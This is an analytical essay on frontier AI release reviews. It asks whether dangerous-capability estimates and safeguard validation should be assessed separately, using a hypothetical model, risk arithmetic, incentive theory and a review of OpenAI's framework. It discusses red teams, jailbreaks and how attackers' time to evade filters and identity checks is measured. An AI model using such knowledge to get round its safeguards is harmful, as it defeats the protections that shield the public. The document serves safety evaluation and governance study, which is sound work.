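# Separating dangerous-capability estimates from validation of safeguards in frontier AI release decisions

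## Two assessments behind the release of an AI model

Before a company releases a powerful new AI model, it has to make two judgements about danger. The first, called the capability estimate, is what serious harm the model could enable if its protections were absent or defeated. The second is whether those protections work as claimed against the people and failures they exist to stop, and testing this is called safeguard validation. In a release review, someone then uses both results to decide whether to let people use the model, and on what terms.

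The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, describes this two-stage process as typical of the industry. Developers first test a model for dangerous capabilities. If they find any, they add safeguards, test those safeguards, and ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A single team could make both judgements, or two teams that never speak to each other could make one each, as could two organisations, one or both of them outside the company. People disagree about which arrangement is best and when, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some vocabulary.

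### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the category by capability, with no minimum size or amount of training computation, and includes the agents that developers build on these models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), some developers use training computation as a rough filter for deciding which models get the full set of tests, though a small model trained mainly on biological data might still get a closer look.

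How dangerous a model is depends on who uses it and for what, so testers start from a threat model, which states who could cause which harm with the AI model, and by what steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that security engineers study threats *to* a system, while AI developers often mean threats *from* it. A release review involves both, since a person who wants to do harm with a protected model must first attack its protections. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common threat models are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

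A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. METR quotes one from Anthropic, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model's capability from causing harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* groups safeguards against misuse by what they do. System safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards stop people who would misuse the model from gaining access. Maintenance safeguards keep the protections working as new attacks appear. The institute leaves out security against theft of the model, but nearly all the company policies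 include it. A thief running a stolen copy would bypass the developer's filters and identity checks. Developers usually combine several safeguards so that harm requires more than one failure. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

Some risk remains even after accounting for the safeguards, and this is called residual risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) borrows the term "risk owner" from older safety engineering for the person responsible for this risk, who decides whether to accept it or put more resources into reducing it.

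### An imagined release

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer going through a review of this kind. The steps below roughly follow that example, with a few details added and the developer's new model named Larch.

The developer's experts begin with a threat model in which a novice tries to make a biological weapon with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. Before training Larch, the company had set the threshold in its policy at significant help to such a person.

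The capability estimate comes next. The testers use a version of Larch that answers every request, not the one customers will see, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. They also put work into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to draw out the most a model can do. They need a comparison as well, because they want to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform the task with Larch than with the other resources they could get.

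If the testers conclude that Larch may well cross the threshold, they do not have to prove that it does. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons.

The developer now has to protect Larch. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, automatic filters that scan each request and answer. It checks customers' identities and bans accounts used to make dangerous requests repeatedly. It also pays people who report a jailbreak (an input that gets round the safeguards), and every 24 hours it fixes the weaknesses they find.

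Then a red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, tries to break these safeguards. Threat-model experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm. Each member of the red team tries to get the protected Larch to answer them, and the developer records how long that takes. Graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected version).

Both results go to the release review. If the residual risk is under the limit, the developer can release Larch. If it is over, the developer can add safeguards and test again, offer the model to fewer people, or hold it back. The work continues after release because the public includes far more potential attackers than any red team. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps attacking its own safeguards for as long as the model is in use, and has one month to fix or restrict the model once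 the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit.

### How the two results depend on each other

The capability estimate comes first because it determines which safeguards Larch needs and how strong they must be. The validation then determines whether the developer may release the capability. However, the two assessments are less separate than this sequence implies, as the arithmetic in the same paper shows.

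Clymer and colleagues express the yearly harm to expect from one route to disaster as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates *R* without the model and again with the protected model. The difference is the risk that the release adds.

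Safeguards are modelled as a delay. Suppose an attacker with the unprotected model makes *r* requests at *Q* per day, reaching a certain chance of success after *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

As an invented example, suppose ten novices a year attempt an attack. Each needs 400 answers from Larch, at ten a day, to have a 10% chance of success, and anyone who stops sooner has no chance. Without safeguards this takes 40 days, and half of the ten would persist that long, which gives 0.5 successful attacks a year. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds a fifth of a day per request, or 80 days, for a total of 120. Only one attacker in twenty would persist that long, so the figure falls to 0.05. If there would be 0.02 successful attacks a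 year without Larch, the release adds 0.03. This is below the developer's limit of 0.04, so Larch passes.

A sound validation of safeguards can still give the wrong answer if the capability estimate it relies on is wrong. Suppose the capability testers made a mistake, and better elicitation would have shown that 100 answers are enough. The safeguards are the same, and the red team's measurement is as good as before. But the attacker needs only 10 days of requests and 20 days of evasion, and at least half of the ten will persist for 30 days. The release therefore adds at least 0.48 attacks a year, twelve times the limit.

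The safeguard assessment can also turn out to be wrong. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on everything, *E*(*r*) drops to nearly zero and Larch is effectively unprotected. How bad that is, and how quickly it becomes bad, again depends on the capability estimate. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk exceeds the limit three months after such a jailbreak, so a developer who can react within one month is in time. A month would be much too slow for a harm that takes a few days to bring about.

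The capability tests inform the success curve for the unprotected model and the rate of requests, and the red team supplies *E*(*r*). Threat-model experts use their judgement to estimate the remaining inputs: how many people try, how patient they are, how much damage they do, and how they would fare without AI. These experts also provide the set of harmful requests, and the unprotected model is the standard for grading the red team's answers. Two assessors who work separately can therefore still make the same mistake if both rely on the same threat model.

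The order of the two assessments can vary. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers start with safeguards strong enough to cover any capabilities the model might turn out to have, and finish the detailed capability tests during a limited release. A model that falls clearly below every threshold may need no safeguard validation for these threats.

### Five degrees of separation

If Larch's developer announced that it kept its two assessments separate, it could be describing any of the arrangements below.

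| Degree | What differs between the two assessments | What they may still have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Separate documents | Each has its own report and its own conclusion | The authors, the tests, the manager |
| Separate methods | Each has its own tests, data and assumptions | The people, who bring their beliefs from one job to the other |
| Separate staff | Nobody works on both | A boss, a budget, a launch date |
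| Separate reporting lines | The two teams answer to different executives | An employer, and whoever sits above both executives |
| Separate organisations | Each comes from a body with its own management | A client, a threat model, a small pool of experts |

Two assessments can be separate in some respects but not in others. When an outside laboratory reruns a developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, the organisations are different but the methods are the same. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "confirmation" and distinguishes it from assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods. Conversely, the same person can apply two quite different methods.

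Capability estimates and safeguards validation can have separate reporting lines that meet at senior leadership, so whether they count as separate depends on which level of the company is considered. Under Amazon's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), capability testers report a crossed threshold to the executive in charge of model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders also review the safeguards report when they decide whether to launch.

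Engineers in other industries have long graded how independent assessors are. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, distinguishes an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. According to Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, the standard requires more independence from the assessor when a failure would have greater consequences. But Omron, a maker of industrial controls, notes that even a unit inside a company may qualify as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate from those of the main development work.

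### Independent of each other, or of the developer

The table describes how independent the two assessors are of each other. People often confuse this with how independent either assessor is of the company that built the model.

Larch's developer could give the capability estimate and the validation to separate internal teams, under executives who rarely talk. The teams would be fairly independent of each other, but both would still depend on the developer for their salaries. If the developer instead gave both jobs to one outside institute, the assessments would come from outside the company but wouldn't be independent of each other, because the biologists who decided how dangerous Larch is might also decide how hard to attack its safeguards. Two outside bodies could be independent of both the developer and each other, whereas a single internal team provides neither kind of independence.

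An assessor from outside the company is not necessarily independent. Ziosi and colleagues call the conditions that let an assessor scrutinise a developer freely "structural independence", and they cite research on early audits that lacked them. In those audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope of the work, and in some cases could block publication of a bad result. *Embedded* evaluators come from an outside organisation but work inside the company, with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes protecting their independence through terms agreed beforehand, including the evaluators' editorial control over the public reports they would publish at least quarterly.

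Financial incentives matter as well as position. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the red team earns large sums for breaking the safeguards and holds no shares in the company, so its members have no financial stake in a launch.

Companies also separate roles in two other ways that are easily confused with separating the two assessments. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers keep the people who assess models apart from those who build them, and some also keep assessors apart from the executives who make the final decision and formally accept the residual risk. A company can do both and still have the same team estimate capabilities and validate safeguards.

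### The question, and what could answer it

For a given AI model and threat model, should the people who estimate the model's capabilities be different from those who validate its safeguards? If so, which of the five degrees of separation should apply, at what stage of the review, and how independent of the developer must each assessor be? What should the assessors still share? Two assessors with different threat models might produce results that nobody can combine, but an error in a shared threat model would affect both assessments.

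The best evidence would come from reviewing many models twice, once with a single team and once with separate teams, and then waiting to see which reviews were right. Without such an experiment, the evidence is indirect. Theoretical arguments can identify the mistakes each arrangement should prevent or cause, but not how often they happen. Written policies and laws show what developers have promised or must do. Experiments on capabilities can show how much an estimate depends on the tester's effort and choices, and experiments on safeguards can show how much the results depend on who attacks and for how long. Records of actual releases can help show whether dividing the work ever changed a decision. Reviews by outside evaluators may show what insiders missed, and on what terms the outsiders worked. Fields such as auditing, banking and nuclear security have much longer experience with independent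 checks, but their reviewers examine different things under different rules, and usually have a better idea of what a failure looks like.

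## Arguments for and against keeping the two assessments apart

The theoretical case for separating the two assessments draws on the arithmetic of how their errors combine and on the assessors' incentives. Some of that arithmetic also counts against separation.

### Risk as a product

The formula used by Clymer and colleagues treats safeguards as a delay. A cruder formula treats them as a gate that either holds or fails, which makes it easier to see what happens when an estimate is wrong:

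*R* = *a* × *h* × *b* × *D*

As before, *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *h* is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker gets the AI model's full help, and *b* is the chance that the safeguards fail and the attacker gets that help. For simplicity, the formula leaves out attacks that would succeed without AI. The capability estimate supplies *h*, safeguard validation supplies *b*, and threat-model experts supply the rest.

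In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) similarly multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the resulting damage. They break the chance of success into steps, and the probability of each step assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

Multiplying average chances can understate the risk when the same people are better at both getting past safeguards and carrying out an attack. Suppose ten people a year try to misuse Larch, the imagined AI model from the previous section. Nine are novices, each with a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and then a 1% chance of succeeding. The tenth is a skilled attacker with a 50% chance of each. Averaged over all ten people, both chances are 5.9%, and multiplying these averages gives an expected 0.035 successful attacks a year.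 The true figure is 0.25, about seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the skilled attacker.

So two separate teams could each report an accurate average, and the release review would still be wrong by a factor of seven. To avoid this, the teams would have to agree beforehand on the kinds of attacker and report results for each.

Analysts of terrorism ran into the same problem with a risk formula that the US Department of Homeland Security used. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula makes no adjustment for correlations among its three factors. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the three factors as a way to think about terrorism but rejected multiplying them to calculate its risk. One reason is that attackers respond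 to defences. The Council explains that they look for targets that are both weak and valuable, so the threat changes whenever the defender strengthens something.

The factors for AI misuse could affect each other in the same way. Better filters on Larch might send some attackers to a competitor's model, while a published jailbreak might attract people who would never have tried. Clymer and colleagues leave this out of their simulation by assuming that a new jailbreak does not change the rate of attempts.

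In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list unsolved problems in risk models, which are structured or quantitative accounts of how a hazard leads to harm. They report that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. Correcting the assumption is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own method. More people would presumably attempt an attack that was more likely to succeed, but their risk models omit this link for computational reasons.

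### When both estimates are wrong together

In the example of the ten attackers, both chances depend on the attacker's skill, so a mistaken assumption about skill can cause errors in both estimates at once. Suppose the threat model describes novices, but the people who try are graduate students in biology. Then *h* is too low because the capability testers measured how much Larch helps novices, and *b* is too low because the red team worked with a novice's resources.

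How much this matters depends on how uncertain the estimates are. In another invented example, the developer expects ten attempts a year and estimates *h* and *b* at 1% each, which gives a central estimate of 0.001 successful attacks a year. It will release Larch only if there is at most a 5% chance that the true figure is above 0.02. We assume that *a* and *D* are known. The errors in *h* and *b* each have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log10 scale, so each true value is within a factor of 3.2 of its estimate about two-thirds of the time.

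Multiplying two factors means adding their logarithms. If the correlation between the errors is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the product on the log scale is

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 2*ρ* × 0.5²)

This is 0.71 for independent errors and 0.95 for errors with a correlation of 0.8. The 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the central estimate, which gives the first two rows below.

| How the developer gets its upper estimate | Multiple of the central estimate | Successful attacks per year | Release? |
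|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the product, independent errors | 15 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 95th percentile of the product, correlation of 0.8 | 36 | 0.036 | No |
| Each factor at its own 95th percentile | 44 | 0.044 | No |

Expected harm, in its usual sense of the average over all the possibilities, is 3.8 times the central estimate when the errors are independent and 11 times when they are correlated. The central estimate itself is 0.001 in every row, so a developer who looked only at central estimates would see no benefit in making the errors independent.

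Using a second team would achieve only part of the table's reduction from 36 to 15. A correlation of 0.8 means that four-fifths of the variance in each error comes from sources the two estimates share. Suppose three-quarters of that shared variance comes from the threat model and the rest from the habits and hopes of a single team. Splitting the team then lowers the correlation to 0.6 and the 95th percentile to 30 times the central estimate, so Larch still fails. The rest of the reduction would require a better threat model, or a second group of experts who wrote their own.

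Separate teams working to the same launch date can still err in the same direction, as they can when they share a threat model. Testers who run out of time tend to underestimate what the AI model can do, and rushed red teams tend to underestimate what attackers can do.

A developer who can afford it could make better use of two teams by having each estimate both *h* and *b*, then averaging their answers on the log scale. Even if each team's own two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the 95th percentile falls to about 13 times the central estimate, provided the teams' errors are independent of each other. That is slightly better than the 15 from giving each team one factor, but it takes twice the work. Jackson and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which developers keep several risk models built on different assumptions, because agreement between the models raises confidence and disagreement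 helps identify the assumptions that matter most.

### The cost of stacked caution

A team that sees only one factor may try to be safe by reporting the high end of its range. If both teams do this, the resulting risk estimate is 44 times the central one, as the last row of the table shows. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes the general effect, also known as "creeping safety". When the inputs are independent, multiplying their upper percentiles gives a still higher percentile of the product. Here the 95th percentiles of *h* and *b* multiply to the 99th percentile of risk. The developer's rule allowed a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, and Larch should have passed under that rule. Combining the two high estimates meant that the developer in effect applied a 1% rule it had not chosen.

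The gap widens with more factors. If *a* and *D* were as uncertain as the other two factors, and all four errors were independent, the true 95th percentile would be 44 times the central estimate, while the stacked figure would be nearly 2,000 times the central estimate.

Conservative assumptions can compound and distort regulators' decisions. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the US Environmental Protection Agency chose a cancer-risk goal for cleaned-up polluted sites and the small share of people who might exceed it, then issued guidance whose methods and exposure figures distorted both choices. Clymer and colleagues use conservative inputs throughout their safety case for AI, but also warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

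When the errors are strongly correlated, though, stacking is nearly right. With a correlation of 0.8, the correct figure is 36, not far below the 44 that stacking gives. How much caution each team should add depends on how much of its error the other team shares, and neither team can tell this from its own results. It would be better for each team to report its full range of estimates and the assumptions behind it, and for someone else to combine them.

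Murray and colleagues show one way to combine the estimates. Their simulation repeatedly draws values from the ranges the experts gave, taking every factor in a given draw from the same expert. An expert who is pessimistic about every factor therefore produces some very bad outcomes, as correlated errors should, whereas mixing experts within a draw would average that pessimism away.

### What the assessors stand to gain

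So far the errors have been accidents. Some errors, however, would suit the people who make them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to do the harmful thing from those based on safeguards. A developer needs the second kind only if the model has dangerous capabilities. If the people who estimate Larch's capabilities must also build or test its safeguards, a high estimate gives them months of extra work and perhaps delays the launch. They can avoid this without falsifying anything, because elicitation has no natural end and they can stop while the estimate is still comfortably low.

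A low estimate then gives whoever validates the safeguards a reason to be less thorough. In the formula, an error in *b* matters in proportion to *h*, so missing a jailbreak seems unimportant if Larch seems barely dangerous. Likewise, an estimator who trusts the safeguards will see little harm in underestimating *h*. Separate teams can rely on each other's work in this way, just as a single team can rely on its own earlier work. But a single team has another reason to test the safeguards less thoroughly. If its red-teamers jailbroke Larch and found it more helpful than the capability tests had shown, they would expose their own team's mistake.

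Gromb and Martimort (2007), in *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise*, analyse a similar reluctance among experts paid to gather two signals about a project that is worth doing only if both are good. The decision-maker cannot observe the experts' effort, and experts can report whatever they like. An expert who is rewarded when the project's outcome confirms the reports has little incentive to gather a second signal that might contradict the first. Getting both signals from one expert therefore requires more than twice the surplus (pay beyond the cost of the effort) needed for one signal. Hiring two experts for one signal each costs less, because the decision-maker can withhold each expert's pay unless the outcome confirms the report and the other expert agrees.

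Their result reverses if the experts can collude on their reports and the decision-maker can also secretly pay one expert to contradict the other. Hiring one expert is then the better choice. Gromb and Martimort conclude that hiring several experts can be counterproductive without public and transparent reporting.

Only part of this carries over to AI releases. In the economists' model, both signals are about whether the project will succeed, and if it goes ahead, the outcome shows who was right. A capability estimate and a safeguard validation address different questions, so one cannot confirm the other, and catastrophes are too rare to show which assessor was wrong. Most of the savings from cross-checking therefore disappear. The reluctance to look for evidence against one's own earlier finding seems more likely to still apply, since it depends only on an assessor preferring not to be contradicted.

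Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue for a different division, in which each side of a proposal has its own advocate. As Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) summarise the argument in *Sequential Advocacy*, an investigator whose pay depends on the final decision is no better off finding one piece of evidence for a proposal and one against it than finding nothing, because the two cancel out. A single investigator therefore has little reason to look for both.

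In Larch's case, this would mean that one team argues that release is dangerous and another argues that it is safe, and each could use evidence about both capabilities and safeguards. The argument does not directly support a different division, in which one team assesses capabilities and the other assesses safeguards.

Beniers and colleagues also consider whether the advocates should search at the same time or in turn. If both search at once, a discovery by one can remove the other's reason to continue. Searching in turn takes longer, but it lets the decision-maker set the second advocate's reward based on what the first one found. A developer could apply this idea by setting the red team's budget and bonuses after the capability estimate is complete, so that a low estimate does not weaken the team's incentive to break the safeguards.

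Separation may also create a new bias. Capability estimators who are blamed for every danger they miss, but not for unnecessary safeguards, have good reason to exaggerate the danger. The size of any of these biases cannot be determined from theory, and most measurements of biased review come from other fields.

### The case for a single team

People who have spent weeks finding out what Larch can do may be best placed to attack its safeguards. They know which answers were useful and which prompts produced them, and a written report will not capture all of that. Murray and colleagues keep the same experts for every parameter in a risk model because estimating one often helps with estimating another. They also warn that experts who estimate small parts of a problem may each imagine a different way the harm could happen, so that their combined estimates don't fit any coherent scenario.

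Suppose the capability testers find that Larch is most useful for troubleshooting, answering hundreds of small questions about failed experiments. A separate red team, unaware of this finding, spends a month trying to extract a complete recipe for a weapon. The filters block every attempt, and the team reports that the safeguards are strong, even though the filters would not have blocked the small questions.

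A similar separation often exists between the groups that build risk scenarios and those that quantify risk, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). Jackson and colleagues write that, as a result, people quantify whatever they have data for, while the scenarios lack the probabilities that a decision needs.

The usual reply is that the two teams can exchange the information they need without sharing staff. Clymer and colleagues divide even the safeguard test between two red teams. The main red team attacks everything except account bans. When its members do something that would have triggered a ban, they keep their accounts but the developer adds time to their scores. The second team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. The results can be combined because both teams measure an attacker's time. Similarly, Larch's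 capability testers could give the red team their transcripts and most useful prompts while withholding their verdict on how dangerous Larch is. This would have prevented the mistake about the recipe, though not every loss of know-how.

The shortage of experts is a harder problem to solve. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the particular danger. A risk model often has tens of parameters, and the experts estimate most of them at about five levels of AI capability. If separating the assessments means dividing this small pool of experts, each assessment may get worse.

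In the worked example, if separation made the errors fully independent, it would be worthwhile unless the standard deviation of each error rose from 0.5 to 0.67, an increase of about a third. But if the teams still shared a threat model and the correlation fell only from 0.8 to 0.6, a rise to 0.53, or about 6%, would cancel the benefit.

AI might make up for some of the shortage. Murray and colleagues had an AI model play the part of five cybersecurity experts, and its estimates closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. Jackson and colleagues worry that this is circular, because the estimator has the same kind of architecture as the systems it assesses. Two separate teams that consulted the same AI model would also share its errors, much as they would share the errors of a common threat model.

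Separating the assessments may also divide responsibility. If Larch contributes to an attack, the capability team can say it warned of some danger, and the safeguard team can say it tested what it was asked to test. Naming one risk owner for the release partly answers this objection. But the risk owner has to understand how the two results fit together, or rely on someone who does, and a mistake by that person can affect both.

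The remaining objection is that if two teams each write half of a safety case, they may leave a gap between the halves that neither checks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues wrote one because existing tests of safeguards form a patchwork that is hard to connect to decisions. Its claim that the risk is low depends on a series of smaller claims about capabilities, harmful requests, the red team and the developer's speed of response. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts. They found that, if the parts were independent, 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be only 70%.

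This is a good reason to have one author, but someone else can judge the argument. Barrett and colleagues themselves want internal and external challengers to search for flaws in it, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Some participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues proposed a similar division, in which developers would produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators would use independent information to check, challenge or extend them. Participants also cautioned that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it.

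Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice mistakes. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to the three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and three errors that conflicted with what he already knew. It provides little evidence about whether a reviewer would catch an error that he and the author both believe.

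### Which assumptions suit which question

Calling an assessment "cautious" is not very informative unless its purpose is clear. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, whereas lower-bound or directional estimates may be enough to decide which mitigations to prioritize.

Larch's developer faces several such questions. To decide whether Larch needs safeguards, it should estimate how dangerous the unprotected model could plausibly be, using the upper end of *h* and setting *b* to 1. To decide whether to release the protected model, it needs the upper end of the whole product, allowing for correlated errors. The stacked figure of 44 would be too high an estimate of that upper end unless the errors were almost perfectly correlated.

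Central estimates are better than cautious ones for choosing between safeguards, such as an improved filter and stricter identity checks. An error that inflates the benefit of both equally does not change which one is better, and Jackson and colleagues point out that risk models with very different damage estimates can still rank the options the same way. Uneven caution is harmful. If the filter team reported its worst case and the identity team its best guess, the developer might spend its money on the wrong safeguard.

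Tests most directly provide lower bounds on danger. When testers get Larch to complete a dangerous task, they know it is at least that capable. When a red team breaks the safeguards in ten hours, the developer knows people with similar skills and resources can do it that quickly. Failing to get a dangerous answer or find a jailbreak proves much less. Lower bounds can therefore be enough to stop a release, but not to show that it is safe.

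Risk models may also produce lower bounds when their users want upper bounds. Participants in the workshop suggested that many current methods do so because their scenarios cover only part of what could go wrong. Murray and colleagues, for example, select a much smaller set from 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They also say that their method probably underestimates the total risk where rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the harm. Taking the 95th percentile of such a model gives a cautious estimate only for the scenarios it includes.

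A single number cannot serve all these purposes, so each team would do better to report several. US rules on drinking water provide a precedent. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe a standard for reporting a central estimate of risk along with upper-bound and lower-bound estimates, and the methods and uncertainties behind them. Nuclear engineers have long chosen between conservative and best-estimate analyses.

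### When separation should help

The arguments on both sides depend on questions that evidence could settle. In theory, keeping the two assessments apart will improve release decisions to the extent that the following conditions hold.

1. The shared errors come mostly from the team. If they do, then a single team that turns out to have underestimated a capability should also tend to have overestimated its safeguards, and this pattern should be weaker where two teams did the work. If it is just as strong with two teams, the cause is more likely to be the threat model or the deadline, and the developer should get a second group to write or challenge the threat model.

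2. The assessors gain from a particular result. Single teams should then report many capabilities just below the threshold, and should attack safeguards less thoroughly after a low capability estimate. Both tendencies should weaken when different people, with their own budgets, do each job.

3. The teams share enough for someone to combine their results. They need the same types of attacker and the same measure of effort, and the red team must try to obtain the kind of help that the capability tests found most useful. Without this, separate validation should miss attacks that outsiders find soon after release.

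4. Splitting the experts does not make either assessment much worse. Comparisons of small and large teams could show how many capabilities or jailbreaks a smaller team misses. The loss that separation can tolerate is small if the threat model remains common to both.

5. Nobody can quietly coordinate or alter the reports. If this matters, separate assessors who are free to publish should contradict the developer, or each other, more often than those who report in private.

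6. The decision is close. With a limit of 0.02 attacks a year, Larch passes if the errors are independent and fails if their correlation is 0.8. With a limit of 0.1 it passes either way, and with a limit of 0.01 it fails either way. Separation should therefore make no difference to most releases, and any effect should appear among AI models whose residual risk is near the limit.

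## What company policies and laws require

AI developers and governments have specified in writing who should assess an AI model and who should check the result. These documents show how much separation they have promised or required, but not how much exists in practice. Anthropic (2026) gives an example of the gap between policy and practice. In the version history of its safety policy, the company reports that during the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers.

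Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The companies borrowed from each other, so agreement among their policies is weak evidence that each company independently concluded that the same arrangement was best.

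### OpenAI's scorecard and its two reports

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the Preparedness team was to use the same tests to estimate an AI model's dangerous capabilities and to judge its safeguards. The team would run each test on a version of the model without safeguards and again on the protected version, then enter a risk level for each version on a scorecard that went from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if the protected version's risk level was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that level was high or lower.

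Suppose the unprotected version of Larch answers 60 of 100 questions about making a weapon and the protected version answers two. The second result shows how Larch responds when someone asks the questions as written. It gives little idea of how long a determined attacker would need to get the other 58 answers, which is what a release decision depends on. OpenAI intended to look for the worst known case in both rounds of testing, but in 2025 it called rerunning capability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach" and stopped doing so.

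OpenAI's 2023 draft provided for more outside checking than its successor does. Independent third parties were to audit both the tests and the safeguards, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would decide how often to hold these audits, and the draft's example scenarios were based on the assumption that the company could find qualified auditors. The Preparedness team was also to send a monthly report to executives and the Board of Directors.

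The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaces the scorecard with two documents. The first is a Capabilities Report, which collects the results of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and OpenAI treats their result as a lower bound on what attackers may eventually get out of the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study.

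If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. The evidence can include how much red-teamers achieve with given resources and how quickly OpenAI fixes a known jailbreak. These measurements describe an attacker's effort, so unlike the old scorecard, they could be used in a calculation like the one by Clymer and colleagues.

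Version 2 therefore separates the documents and, to a large extent, the methods, but OpenAI does not specify which staff write the reports, so one team could write both. The same Safety Advisory Group judges both reports and approves the threat models behind them. If it wrongly approves a threat model in which only novices attack, the mistake will affect both judgements, even if separate teams wrote the reports.

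The group also has little independence from the company's management. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The chief executive or designee also makes the final decision on a release, and can do so without the group's participation. The Board can reverse that decision.

OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate capabilities or attack safeguards if it thinks a release warrants this and suitable testers are available. The framework has no rule on whether the same testers may do both. It also no longer includes the 2023 promise that third parties would audit the evaluations, although OpenAI still commits to independent audits of its security.

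Under version 2, OpenAI starts work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. This should weaken one incentive to underestimate the model's capabilities, because a high estimate causes less delay when work on the safeguards has already begun.

OpenAI also reuses safeguards, and expects most releases to need little new testing of them. A modest model update may skip the process entirely if an existing Safeguards Report covers the risk. This could go wrong as it did in the first Larch example. If an update lets an attacker succeed with 100 answers instead of 400, the old red-team measurement is still accurate but no longer shows that the model is safe. OpenAI does require a new review after an unexpectedly large gain in capability, but this depends on someone noticing the gain.

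Capability estimates and safeguard validation partly overlap when the harm is something a model might cause on its own initiative. One argument that OpenAI accepts in a Safeguards Report is that the model cannot act autonomously for long enough to do the damage, and the evidence for this is a capability test. The safeguard team would repeat any errors in the capability team's result if it relied on that result, and would be making a second capability estimate if it ran its own test.

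*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the safeguards sections of the framework's second version generally set no level of assurance. OpenAI commits to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but gives no number for what counts as sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group can therefore decide how much validation is enough after it has seen the capability estimate and the launch plans.

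### OpenAI's unfinished revision

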